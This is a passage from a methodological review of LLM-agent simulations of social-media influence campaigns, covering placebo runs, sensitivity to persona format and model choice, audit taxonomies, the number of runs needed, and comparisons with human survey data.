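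The model's default also affects the campaign's own messages, and a matched baseline doesn't remove this effect. Nasim and Fay found that campaign accounts did not always argue for their assigned side, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. After subtracting the baseline, they found that opinion changes matched the evidence for a claim more closely than the campaign's role. A campaign for a false claim may therefore fail because its accounts argue badly or even argue for the other side. To detect this, Nasim and Fay had a classifier label every message by the side it supported, without telling it which campaign the message came from.

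### A placebo campaign

A campaign run usually has more posts than its baseline, as well as a different message. The extra posts lengthen prompts, take up space in feeds and give agents more to respond to. In the Storhampton experiment by Puelma Touzel and colleagues, Glenn's higher rate of app use means that the comparison with the control can't separate the effect of his message from the effect of his being more active.

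The placebo run suggested earlier for reach and hashtags could also help with stance. Its posts should match the campaign's in number, timing and length, but cover an unrelated topic such as library opening hours. Researchers would need to test how well this works. A related precaution is to compare campaigns at equal exposure. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) did this and found no reliable advantage for distributed sources.

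In the four-arm example, suppose agreement ends at 0.55 with the placebo. The 0.02 difference from the baseline is the effect of volume, and the 0.05 difference from the campaign is the effect of posting about Bill instead of libraries.

Persuasion may not account for all of that 0.05 either. The KAIST monologues show that agents can change sides just by writing about a topic, so a campaign that gets the audience talking about Bill could cause drift that would be absent from a run where nobody mentions him. If the model is biased towards Bill, the campaign gains support even if its arguments are weak. A second placebo could test for this by having the accounts post neutrally about the mayoral election, for example by announcing debates and explaining how to vote. If agreement rises to 0.58 with these posts, the campaign's case for Bill accounts for only 0.02 of the original 0.20.

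## Results produced by instructions, persona format and choice of model

Matched baselines and placebo runs use the same prompts and model as the campaign run, so they can't show how much a result depends on those choices. Prompts can tell agents to do what the researcher later measures. Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different behaviour because one is a paragraph and the other a list. Different models can respond differently to the same prompt. The table shows how each of these artefacts can affect the four outcome measures.

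| What differs | Reach | Narrative adoption | Stance shift | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Changes if likes or re-shares decide what others see | Changes if prompts ask agents to share or to use a hashtag | Changes if personas set scepticism or stubbornness | Changes if personas name groups to love or hate |
| Form of the prompt | Changes if agents re-share different authors | Changes if agents choose different actions | Unknown; the experiments below don't measure it | Changes in some models |
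| Model | Changes little where fixed rules choose actions and feeds | Changes because models copy at different rates | Changes with the model's default views | Can change in size and direction |

### Outcomes written into the prompt

Allegrini and colleagues gave all the ordinary agents in BotVerse a sceptical outlook. Alex89's persona, for instance, describes him as thinking critically "to avoid falling for disinformation". If a campaign changed few agents' minds there, these descriptions could be the reason.

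Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues give each agent a numerical stubbornness value in the prompt that updates its opinion, with an explanation that a higher value means less change. How far an agent moves therefore depends partly on how the model interprets that number. The team also tested several ways of describing opinions and chose a scale from 0 to 100 because it gave the most stable behaviour. Choosing for stability is a sensible precaution against drift, but it could also favour prompts that make agents harder to influence.

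*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* measures turnout, which the agents' personas already describe. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave agents labels such as "consistent progressive voter" or "conservative-leaning low-turnout" to keep their behaviour consistent. The treated and control groups both have these labels, so the labels alone don't create the difference in turnout between the groups. But they limit how large that difference can be, because a consistent voter can hardly become more likely to vote and a low-turnout agent is instructed to stay at home.

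Instructions about behaviour can have less obvious effects. If a prompt tells agents to prefer likes to replies, comments will be rare and cascades shallow, however engaging the campaign is. The instruction could also reduce reach in simulations where posts without comments get a popularity score of zero, as in the *Knowledge Boundary* sandbox.

When researchers tell campaign accounts to spread a hashtag, as Orlando and colleagues did, the accounts' own use of it shows only that they followed the prompt.

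A matched baseline doesn't correct for an instruction to be sceptical, because the instruction may have almost no effect without a campaign to doubt and a large effect with one.

### Removing or reversing an instruction

The simplest way to test whether an instruction produced a result is to delete the instruction and run the simulation again. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) did this in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* with 500 agents that shared news, reposted and followed one another for 5,000 steps. They ran each setting with ten random seeds and built the personas from a US voter survey. The personas described agents as hating any party, group or politician that the survey respondent had rated 10 or below out of 100, and as loving any rated 90 or above.

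The team first removed these love and hate lists, then the statement of party identity (such as "You are a strong Democrat"), and finally the agent's 2020 vote. Agents kept their general ideology, demographics and most important political issues.

With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. Removing only the love and hate lists didn't change this. Removing the party statement as well made cross-party ties much more common, moving them towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. Michailidis and colleagues describe the network as moving "toward almost full integration", which is too strong if only about a fifth of ties crossed party lines.

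Removing the same statements only from the short public biographies that agents see for one another had little effect. The division therefore came mainly from what the prompt told each agent about itself.

The deletions also affected different measures. Before the simulation, the team asked agents to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between agents' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than in the survey. Deleting the love and hate lists removed this excess, but agents still attributed good traits to their own side and bad traits to the other. That changed only after the team deleted the party statement. Researchers who test only one measure can therefore miss an instruction's effect on another.

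In another test, the team told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political division stayed the same, but as the political statements disappeared, agents divided more over soccer, although never as much as they had over politics. A simulated network can therefore divide over a topic simply because the prompt mentions it.

Deleting part of a persona removes information about the respondent as well as an instruction. Real partisans may also avoid following the other side, so a large change in results doesn't prove that the full persona was wrong. Michailidis and colleagues recommend using deletions to measure how much a conclusion depends on the persona, and advise against using them to search for the correct persona.

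Researchers can also reverse an instruction to see how much a result depends on it. In an invented example, a campaign's directional lift is 0.04 when personas describe agents as sceptical, 0.12 when they don't mention scepticism or trust, and 0.25 when they describe agents as trusting. Each baseline uses the same personas as its campaign run. Changing one line in the personas from sceptical to trusting raises the lift about sixfold, so the size of the lift is weak evidence about the campaign. A comparison of two campaigns may still be sound if the same campaign does better with all three versions of the personas.

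### One persona in three formats

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested whether the layout of a persona matters when its meaning stays the same. Their agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

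Ye and colleagues wrote the persona of a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff as a paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table. They ran 30 ten-round games for each format, with both players' personas in the same format. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

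*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up by the same team, gives similar figures and adds results for the table format. The figures below are changes in cooperation, in percentage points.

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
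| Paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

DeepSeek was therefore not immune to format, although the comparison between paragraph and list makes it look that way.

The wording also changed slightly. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", but the list has a separate command to "Stay strategic and competitive", which emphasizes competition more and could explain part of the gap. Small differences in wording can't explain the whole effect, because the table contains the same four commands as the list, with a label beside each, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 74 points more often with the table than with the list.

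The effect of persona format also depended on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 agents played against four simple programs, such as one that always defects, switching the persona from a paragraph to a table changed cooperation by an average of 59 points, but the difference was only 1 point when two agents played each other. Switching from a paragraph to a list changed cooperation by 27 points against the programs and 75 points between agents. Testing a persona on one agent at a time therefore can't show how much its format will matter once agents interact.

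The format of the game history had much less effect. Ye and colleagues showed agents the earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. In the follow-up, the largest difference in cooperation between these versions was 13.8 points for Gemini, 6.2 for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. Only the GPT-5.2 difference was statistically significant, but the Gemini estimate is too large to be good evidence that history format has no effect on that model.

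### From the game to a campaign

The 76-point gap was measured in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can't be used to estimate how much persona format would change hashtag adoption or stance in an influence campaign. Players in the game have only two actions, and one defection can start a series of retaliations, whereas an audience agent reads posts from many accounts and can ignore them all. The experiment does support the conclusion that researchers can't assume persona format is harmless, or that a check on one model covers others.

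The follow-up also tested persona format in the team's echo-chamber simulation, where agents with fixed stances discuss AI regulation. Each persona was either a list that gave the agent's stance as a number from −2 to 2, with a key, or a paragraph that gave the stance in words.

With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, so the persona format barely changed how often they posted, reposted or replied. But stance assortativity was 0.194 lower when the persona was written as a paragraph. In the May paper, going from the lowest to the highest level of homophily in the starting network raised stance assortativity by only 0.145. Counting reposts alone would have missed the effect of format, because agents reposted about as often but chose different authors to repost.

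The direction of the persona format's effect depended on the model. Writing the persona as a paragraph lowered the share of interactions within stance groups by 0.051 for GPT-5.2 but raised it by 0.072 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same change would make one audience look less fragmented and the other more so. Because the agents' stances were fixed, the experiment can't show whether format also changes how easily a campaign persuades them.

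### The same campaign on another model

Changing the model can reverse an effect even when the baseline population also runs on the new model. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), giving agents high openness, a personality trait, raised the extremity of opinions by 0.147 relative to a baseline population. The effect stayed positive under seven other changes to the set-up, including the feed, memory and temperature, but became −0.068 when the agents ran on a Qwen model. The effect on the variance of opinions kept the same sign throughout. The paper's audit table gives no uncertainty for these differences, so the reversed effect may not be distinguishable from zero.

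Default opinions are one reason a campaign might do better on one model than another. If agents find arguments for their model's default side more convincing, the campaign's lift will depend on the model even after researchers subtract drift.

Safety training could make a campaign look weak. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid false statements, so campaign agents may soften their messages or refuse to write them. Audience agents may correct false claims that many people would ignore. Training models to be agreeable could have the opposite effect by making the audience too easy to persuade. These effects are plausible but unmeasured. A direct test would be to run the same campaign on versions of one model with and without safety training.

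*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a survey simulation to compare three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The models answered 59 economics questions as members of groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. Relative to the human survey, differences between groups were about 70% as large for the base models and about twice as large for the assistant versions.

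Simulations that run on GPT, Claude or Gemini use the assistant versions of these models. If those versions also exaggerate group differences in a social network, the audience will be too divided before the campaign starts, and opponents may be too hard to convince and sympathisers too easy. The assistant versions also repeated the same two-word phrases much more across their answers, so agents that merely write alike could appear to have adopted the campaign's narrative. The study did not include a campaign, and it can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of the developers' training.

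Using several models in one simulation can also make it hard to tell whether personas or models caused a result. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, agents with more education and more demanding occupations run on GPT-4.1, while others run on two smaller versions of it. If graduates responded differently to a message, the cause could be their personas or their model. Running every agent on the same model would rule out model differences as the cause.

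### A taxonomy and an audit card

Ye and colleagues organise checks for such artefacts in TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations. It distinguishes design changes, which alter the simulated system, from representation changes, which alter only how the system is presented in the prompts.

| Type of change | Level | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Agent | Model; persona content; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
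| Design | Interaction | Rules for who interacts and how; the intervention |
| Design | System | Network, feed and platform rules; size and make-up of the population |
| Representation | All | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording; presentation of history; opening and order of turns |

Specifying an outcome in the instructions and choosing a model are design decisions, while the layout of a persona is a matter of representation. The boundary isn't always clear. Ye and colleagues list replacing "Left" with "Democrat" in a persona as a change of representation. But when Michailidis and colleagues removed the party statement, it had a large effect even though agents kept their ideology, so a party label can add something that an ideological label doesn't.

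The Social Simulation Audit Card applies the taxonomy to a specific claim. Researchers first state the claim and choose which changes to test. For each change, they decide whether it is relevant, meaning that it corresponds to a meaningful difference in the social world. The homophily of a network is relevant to a claim about echo chambers, but the use of bullet points isn't. Before seeing the results, they also define what would count as preserving the claim. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and choose one of four verdicts:

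- Robust means that the claim survives the tested changes.
- Scope-limited means that it holds only under certain relevant conditions, which the researchers must state.
- Implementation-sensitive means that it depends on a choice that shouldn't matter.
- Inconclusive means that the evidence isn't complete or precise enough to decide.

Ye and colleagues classify a claim of stable cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma as implementation-sensitive because the persona's format changed the result so much.

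TRAILS does not cover the sensitivity of the measures themselves, which Ye and colleagues treat as part of a later evaluation stage. This matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the software counts choices, but a campaign study may use a judge model to measure the outcome. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) reviews evidence that a language model's coding of text can change with the prompt, the order of examples, and whether the model answers yes or no or gives a probability. A stance shift could therefore remain after every check in TRAILS but disappear when another judge model scores the same posts.

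### Auditing a claim about coordination

Orlando and colleagues found that audience agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when campaign accounts didn't know their teammates, and 1.02 times when they did. Suppose researchers audit the claim that knowing teammates increases audience re-shares. They decide in advance that the claim still holds after a change if the difference, originally 0.27, stays above 0.10. The results in this table are invented.

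| Change | Type | Relevant to the claim? | Difference in re-shares | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the teammates' names but remove the order to coordinate | Design | Yes | 0.04 | No |
| Show only posts from followed accounts | Design | Yes | 0.19 | Yes |
| Rewrite the personas as lists | Representation | No | 0.24 | Yes |
| Run all agents on another model | Design | No | 0.02 | No |

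The verdict would be "implementation-sensitive", because a general claim about campaigns shouldn't depend on which model plays the agents. If the claim had held with a different model, the verdict would be "scope-limited", because the names would increase re-shares only when combined with an order to coordinate.

The published experiment is inconclusive because the team used one model and didn't test the names without the order. A claim about stance would also need tests with different question wordings or judges.

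### Sensitivity and cost

Every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. Survey answers depend on the wording of questions, and older agent-based models depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with it. Social scientists, for example, use multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices. Simulations with language models need similar procedures, especially because it is hard to predict how a change in a prompt will affect behaviour. The 74-point gap between the list and the table supports this argument, since few people reading those two personas would have expected it.

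A related objection is that language-model agents aren't human, so researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses. Ye and colleagues accept that a claim may be weaker than evidence from people even if it survives an audit. But they argue that such a claim deserves more weight than one that fails, and that stronger audits matter because researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies.

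The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. TRAILS has 13 dimensions, including the model. Suppose a team tests the original set-up and 12 variants, each changing one of the other dimensions, on four models. With 30 campaign runs and 30 baselines for each combination, it would need 13 × 4 × 60 = 3,120 runs. For comparison, five iterations of the turnout simulation took about 19,200 CPU-hours and over three million calls to OpenAI's models.

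Ye and colleagues reply that stronger claims need more thorough audits. An exploratory study needs only modest checks, while a claim about policy needs the most thorough ones. They recommend starting with the design choices closest to the claimed mechanism and testing several reasonable alternatives for each, including more than one model family. They also recommend reporting what remains untested.

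This makes audits practical, but researchers have to guess which choices matter. Ye and colleagues write that "one cannot tell which dimensions matter without auditing them". In their May paper, feed size had a significant effect on echo chambers among GPT-5.2 agents, but activity didn't. In their October follow-up, they found the opposite for the same model, and more frequent activity strengthened echo chambers in all four models they tested. A team that had used the May results to decide what to audit would have checked feed size and left out activity.

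## How many runs and question wordings a result needs

Every check on a simulation requires more runs, so researchers have to decide how many runs each comparison needs. The thousands of posts that a single run can produce are not independent pieces of evidence, so having many posts does not justify using only a few runs.

Statistical tests should use the run as the unit of analysis, counting each run as one observation, because the agents in a run read and answer one another and their posts are therefore not independent. If an early post criticising Bill happens to attract a few re-shares, hundreds of later posts may echo it, while with another random seed the same post might disappear from the feeds within a step. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to treat a model's individual responses as if they came from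 independent participants. Nasim and Fay avoid this mistake by treating each run as one replicate, and Olejnik and colleagues avoid it by basing their tests on matched pairs of runs.

What changes between runs also matters. Nasim and Fay generated 20 networks, each with its own personas and starting attitudes, and used the same 20 for every topic. Their results therefore cover some variation between audiences. If a team keeps one network and one set of personas and changes only the random seed, even 100 runs provide evidence about only that audience.

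### The design effect

The design effect measures how much precision a study loses because its observations come in clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. For clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Here *m* is the number of observations per cluster, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

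Suppose a study has 3 runs with 1,000 posts each and an intra-run correlation of 0.05, so 95% of the variation is between posts in the same run. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 3,000 posts provide only as much information as about 59 independent posts.

| Design | Posts in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of 1,000 posts | 3,000 | 59 |
| 3 runs of 10,000 posts | 30,000 | 60 |
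| 30 runs of 100 posts | 3,000 | 504 |
| 30 runs of 1,000 posts | 30,000 | 589 |

Collecting ten times as many posts per run adds almost no information, because a run can never provide more information than 1/ICC independent posts, which is 20 in this example. Spreading the same 3,000 posts over 30 runs provides more than eight times as much information.

Even an effective sample size of 59 is optimistic for a significance test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in a standard formula gives only an approximation. With three runs, researchers also have only three values to estimate the variation between runs from.

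Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.05. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent answers.

Ignoring the clusters changes the apparent precision of the estimated effect but not the estimate itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this makes the error hard to spot. In the example with 3 runs of 1,000 posts, the standard error would look about seven times too small. A difference of half the correct standard error, which could easily be due to chance, would appear to have a p-value of about 0.0004.

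### What a few runs can prove

Olejnik and colleagues used a sign-flip test on their 13 matched pairs, and the test shows how strong the evidence from a few runs can be. Swapping the campaign and baseline labels in a pair flips the sign of its difference. The p-value is the share of sign combinations whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

With three pairs of campaign and baseline runs, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of plus and minus signs. Even if the campaign run beats its baseline in every pair, the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, because the all-plus and all-minus combinations are equally extreme. For *n* pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

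| Matched pairs | Smallest p-value | A study with this many runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Puelma Touzel and colleagues |
| 3 | 0.25 | Orlando and colleagues, preprint |
| 5 | 0.0625 | Buitrago López and colleagues |
| 6 | 0.031 | |
| 8 | 0.008 | Nasim and Fay, timing experiment |
| 10 | 0.002 | Michailidis and colleagues |
| 13 | 0.0002 | Olejnik and colleagues |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | Ye and colleagues |

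Not all of these studies paired their runs, so the p-values are the lowest that the same number of matched pairs could give. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. A study that tests three outcomes and corrects for this by multiplying its smallest p-value by three needs at least seven.

A t-test can give a smaller p-value than the sign-flip test. For three differences of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, the t-test gives 0.014 and the sign-flip test gives 0.25. But the t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that.

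The preprint by Orlando and colleagues shows how much the unit of analysis matters. The average similarity between campaign accounts' posts was 0.89 when the accounts didn't know their teammates and 0.90 when they did. The paper reports p below 0.001 for this difference, using a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values. Each value was the similarity of one pair of posts, and the test pooled all pairs from three runs per setting.

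If the ten campaign accounts wrote 100 posts in a run, those posts would form 4,950 pairs, with each post appearing in 99 of them. The pairs therefore overlap, and the accounts also read one another's posts. Six unpaired runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test comparing runs could not give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10. The same paper does not test its hashtag adoption shares because three data points per setting are too few, and that reasoning also applies to text similarity. The rise in similarity may be real, but three runs per setting can't establish it at p below 0.001 without further assumptions.

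The minimum number of runs isn't enough to detect a small effect. Nasim and Fay used eight runs for most combinations of campaign schedules. The campaign arguing for the claim gained 0.042 more, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the two sides spent their budgets on different schedules. The 95% interval ran from −0.001 to 0.072, so eight runs left it uncertain whether there was any difference.

Researchers can estimate how many pairs they need by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences across pairs. In *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a simulation study in which agents plan movements with their families, this ratio was about 0.90 for the weakest effect. The study needed about 16 matched configurations for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, after correcting for three outcomes. An effect half as large would need more than 50, because the required number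 is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

### When one wording moves every agent

Running a simulation more times doesn't correct for a question whose wording makes all agents more likely to agree. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in a product survey. Each language-model persona was a shopper with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. The persona read what a customer had said about wanting to buy sneakers or boots, then answered yes or no to whether it would be interested in the same product. A Mistral language model generated 50 paraphrases for sneakers and 25 for boots. Helm and Priebe put each paraphrase to 100 personas 20 times on each of ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families, making 1.5 million requests in all.

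Their statistical model works with the logit of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. For each persona and wording,

logit(chance of yes) = persona's baseline + message effect + *u* + *e*.

The term *u* is the shift that a wording causes in every persona, and *e* is the extra shift in one particular persona. The statistical model's main parameter, ρ, is the share of the wording variance that comes from *u*. At ρ = 0, a wording affects each persona independently, and at ρ = 1 it shifts all of them together. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for nine language models. The team couldn't estimate ρ for the tenth, the smallest Qwen model, because it always answered yes.

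A question's wording can change the answers substantially. Estimates for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model imply that a wording one standard deviation more appealing than average raises a persona's chance of saying yes from 50% to about 74%.

Researchers often compare two messages with the sign test, which counts how many personas prefer each one, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each preference. Both assume that personas provide independent evidence. Suppose two messages are equally appealing, but the wordings chosen for message A happen to be a little warmer. If 35 of 50 personas then prefer A, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.007. Asking more personas makes the p-value smaller, although they are all reacting to the same few wordings.

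Helm and Priebe showed this by splitting the 50 sneaker paraphrases in half and testing one half against the other. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant preference is a false positive. A valid test should produce a false positive about 5% of the time, but in some settings the sign and Wilcoxon tests produced one more than 80% of the time. The table shows false-positive rates for four of the models with five paraphrases per message and five repeats.

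| Model | Sign test, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | Permutation test, 10 personas | Permutation test, 50 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 18% | 54% | 5% | 6% |
| Mistral 14B | 20% | 59% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 8B | 28% | 71% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 14B | 32% | 68% | 5% | 6% |

The paper's equations give both messages the same *u*, which would cancel out if the messages were equally appealing. The false positives arise because each message has its own set of wordings, as in the experiment. This distinction matters for stance questions.

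### The permutation test

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the wording, not the persona, as the unit of analysis:

1. For each numbered pair of wordings, average the yes answers over all personas and repeats, separately for message A and message B, and subtract B from A.
2. Average these differences over all the pairs of wordings.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
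4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose six pairs of wordings give differences of 0.08, 0.05, 0.11, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, averaging 0.053. Four of the 64 possible sign combinations give an average at least this far from zero, so p = 4/64 = 0.0625. The result isn't significant at the 5% level, however many personas answered, because one difference is slightly negative.

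This is the same sign-flip test as before, so with five wordings the p-value can't fall below 0.0625. Yet Helm and Priebe report that their test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of samples with five wordings, at a threshold of 0.05. This is probably because they drew sign flips at random instead of listing all 32 combinations, so an estimated p-value could fall below 0.05 by chance. The 0.0625 minimum also means that their theorem, which says the test will always detect a real effect given enough personas, can't hold for an exact test with five wordings at that threshold.

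Adding wordings still helps more than adding repeats. With 50 personas and five wordings, going from five repeats to 20 left the detection rate for Mistral 8B at 16%. Using the same number of requests for 20 wordings with five repeats raised it to 67%. For Qwen 32B, the rate was 28% with five wordings and five repeats, 29% with 20 repeats, and 90% with 20 wordings. Some of this gain comes from no longer being limited by having only five wordings, so going from 10 wordings to 20 would probably help less. In simulations with different budgets, the best strategy in nearly all settings kept the numbers of personas, wordings and repeats in the ratio 1:10:1.

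Two other studies also found that repeats add little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of model calls on a knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot, which added new questions first and then new prompt wordings.

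A result from one model may not hold for another, however many wordings are tested. Helm and Priebe found that Mistral 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen 8B preferred boots. They state in the abstract that the direction of an effect can change even within one model family, but the reversal they describe in the text is between two families. Within each family, the size of the effect rose and fell irregularly as models got larger, peaking at 14 billion parameters. They recommend treating every conclusion as specific to the model tested and repeating the study on other models.

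### From shoppers to stance questions

Unlike this survey, a campaign study lets researchers ask the same questions in the campaign run and its matched baseline. If a wording makes every agent more likely to say that Bill would be a good mayor, it does so in both runs, and most of the shift cancels out. *Who Gets Named*, for example, gave four models the same prompts, which made comparisons between the models more precise. But if a team words the question differently before and after the campaign, or in the two runs, the difference in wording can look like a stance shift.

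Even when researchers use identical wordings, their results may depend on which ones they choose, because a campaign may affect answers to some wordings more than others. If campaign accounts keep calling Bill "a safe pair of hands", agents may become more likely to agree that he is a safe choice but no more likely to agree that he would be a good mayor. A researcher who asks only about safety would overestimate the campaign's effect.

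The shoppers also never talked to one another, but audience agents do, so a campaign study needs both several runs and several wordings. Researchers can calculate the directional lift for each matched pair under each wording. They can then average over wordings to get one lift per pair and test whether the result would hold in new runs, or average over pairs to get one lift per wording and test whether it would hold with new questions. Even fifty wordings would not show whether a result from one matched pair would hold in new runs.

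If the simulator can save each agent's state, the researcher can ask a survey question in several wordings without rerunning the simulation. Each new wording of the campaign's messages, however, needs new runs because the audience may react differently.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a run with 100 audience agents takes 5,000 model calls, and asking all of them one wording before and after the campaign takes another 200. A matched pair with *M* wordings then costs 10,000 + 400*M* calls. With *n* pairs, the variance of the average lift is roughly

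variance = (variance between pairs / *n*) + (variance between wordings / *M*).

This leaves out the randomness of individual answers, which mostly averages out over 100 agents. The table assumes a budget of 300,000 calls and standard deviations of 0.06 between pairs and 0.04 between wordings. All the figures are invented.

| Wordings | Matched pairs the budget allows | Standard error of the lift |
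|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.017 |
| 40 | 11 | 0.019 |

With one wording, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.04. Using 10 or 20 wordings reduces the standard error by more than half, but using 40 leaves too little money for runs.

Testing three models leaves 100,000 calls for each. With 10 wordings, that is enough for seven matched pairs per model, and a sign-flip test on seven pairs can give a p-value as low as 0.016. With 20 wordings, it is enough for only five pairs, which is too few for the test to reach significance for any single model.

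A research team can plan its own study as follows:

1. Choose the main outcome and the smallest lift worth detecting.
2. Run a pilot on one model, with about five matched pairs and eight wordings, to estimate how much the lift varies between pairs and between wordings.
3. Choose at least two models from different families and divide the budget between them. Each model needs its own baselines.
4. For each model, set aside at least six matched pairs, or seven for three outcomes, and more if the smallest lift worth detecting requires them.
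5. Use the remaining calls for more wordings, with one answer per agent and wording, until another matched pair would reduce the standard error more.
6. Run the main study with new seeds, and report the lift and its uncertainty separately for each model.

Some evidence suggests that pilots can guide such decisions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths tests in which many problems were variants of one template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 when they came from 100. Pilot data on other questions predicted a ratio of 3.49 between the two standard deviations, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. A pilot of five simulation pairs would be less reliable, so it makes sense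 to plan for a few more pairs than the pilot suggests.

If the budget can't cover the plan, the team can test fewer campaigns or simulate a smaller audience, and should cut the number of runs only as a last resort. Nasim and Fay's 992 runs included 20 baselines for each of their eight claims and 16 runs for each campaign condition. This was feasible partly because each run had only 30 audience agents, but they acknowledge that such a small audience limits them to detecting relatively large effects.

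## Checks against human data

More runs and more question wordings make a simulated result more reliable, but only a comparison with human data can show whether people would behave the same way. Researchers can compare opinions before the campaign, changes in opinion after a message, or patterns in the whole population, such as how far an effect spreads through a network.

A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Matching the agents' starting opinions to a survey doesn't show how easily they change their minds. Agents that respond to a message almost as people do can still produce the wrong population pattern, because small errors compound as posts spread. Suppose each post or share leads, on average, to 0.5 further shares among people and 0.8 among agents. One original post then grows into 2 posts among people (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and 5 among agents.

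A simulation can also produce a correct population total when its parts are wrong. If agents are twice as easy to persuade as people but see half as many messages, the two errors can cancel.

### Starting opinions

Jang and colleagues asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions and compared the answers with national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position when the personas ran on GPT-6-sol.

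| Question | Personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 90 | 68 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment | 43 | 54 |
| Adapting to climate change or switching to renewables | 97 | 70 |
| Renewable-energy technology or recycling technology | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work or higher parental-leave benefits | 100 | 61 |
| More childcare support or a better curriculum | 79 | 58 |
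| Tax benefits or cash support for families | 11 | 56 |
| Easier home loans or housing priority for young families | 98 | 53 |

The average gap is 31 percentage points. Guessing 50% for every question would have reduced it to 9 points, because the real public was fairly evenly divided on most questions.

The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the survey found one group more supportive than another, the personas got the direction right 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Among the 39 comparisons where the human difference was more than 5 points, they got the direction right 14 times and reversed it 19 times, so small, noisy survey differences don't explain the failure.

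More detailed personas didn't close the gap. It averaged 41 points without a persona, 30 with only sex, age, education and region, and 31 with a full life story. Newer models weren't consistently better, since the older GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 30 points. The gap was similar when personas answered the original questionnaire (31 points) and when American personas answered a different set of questions (33 points).

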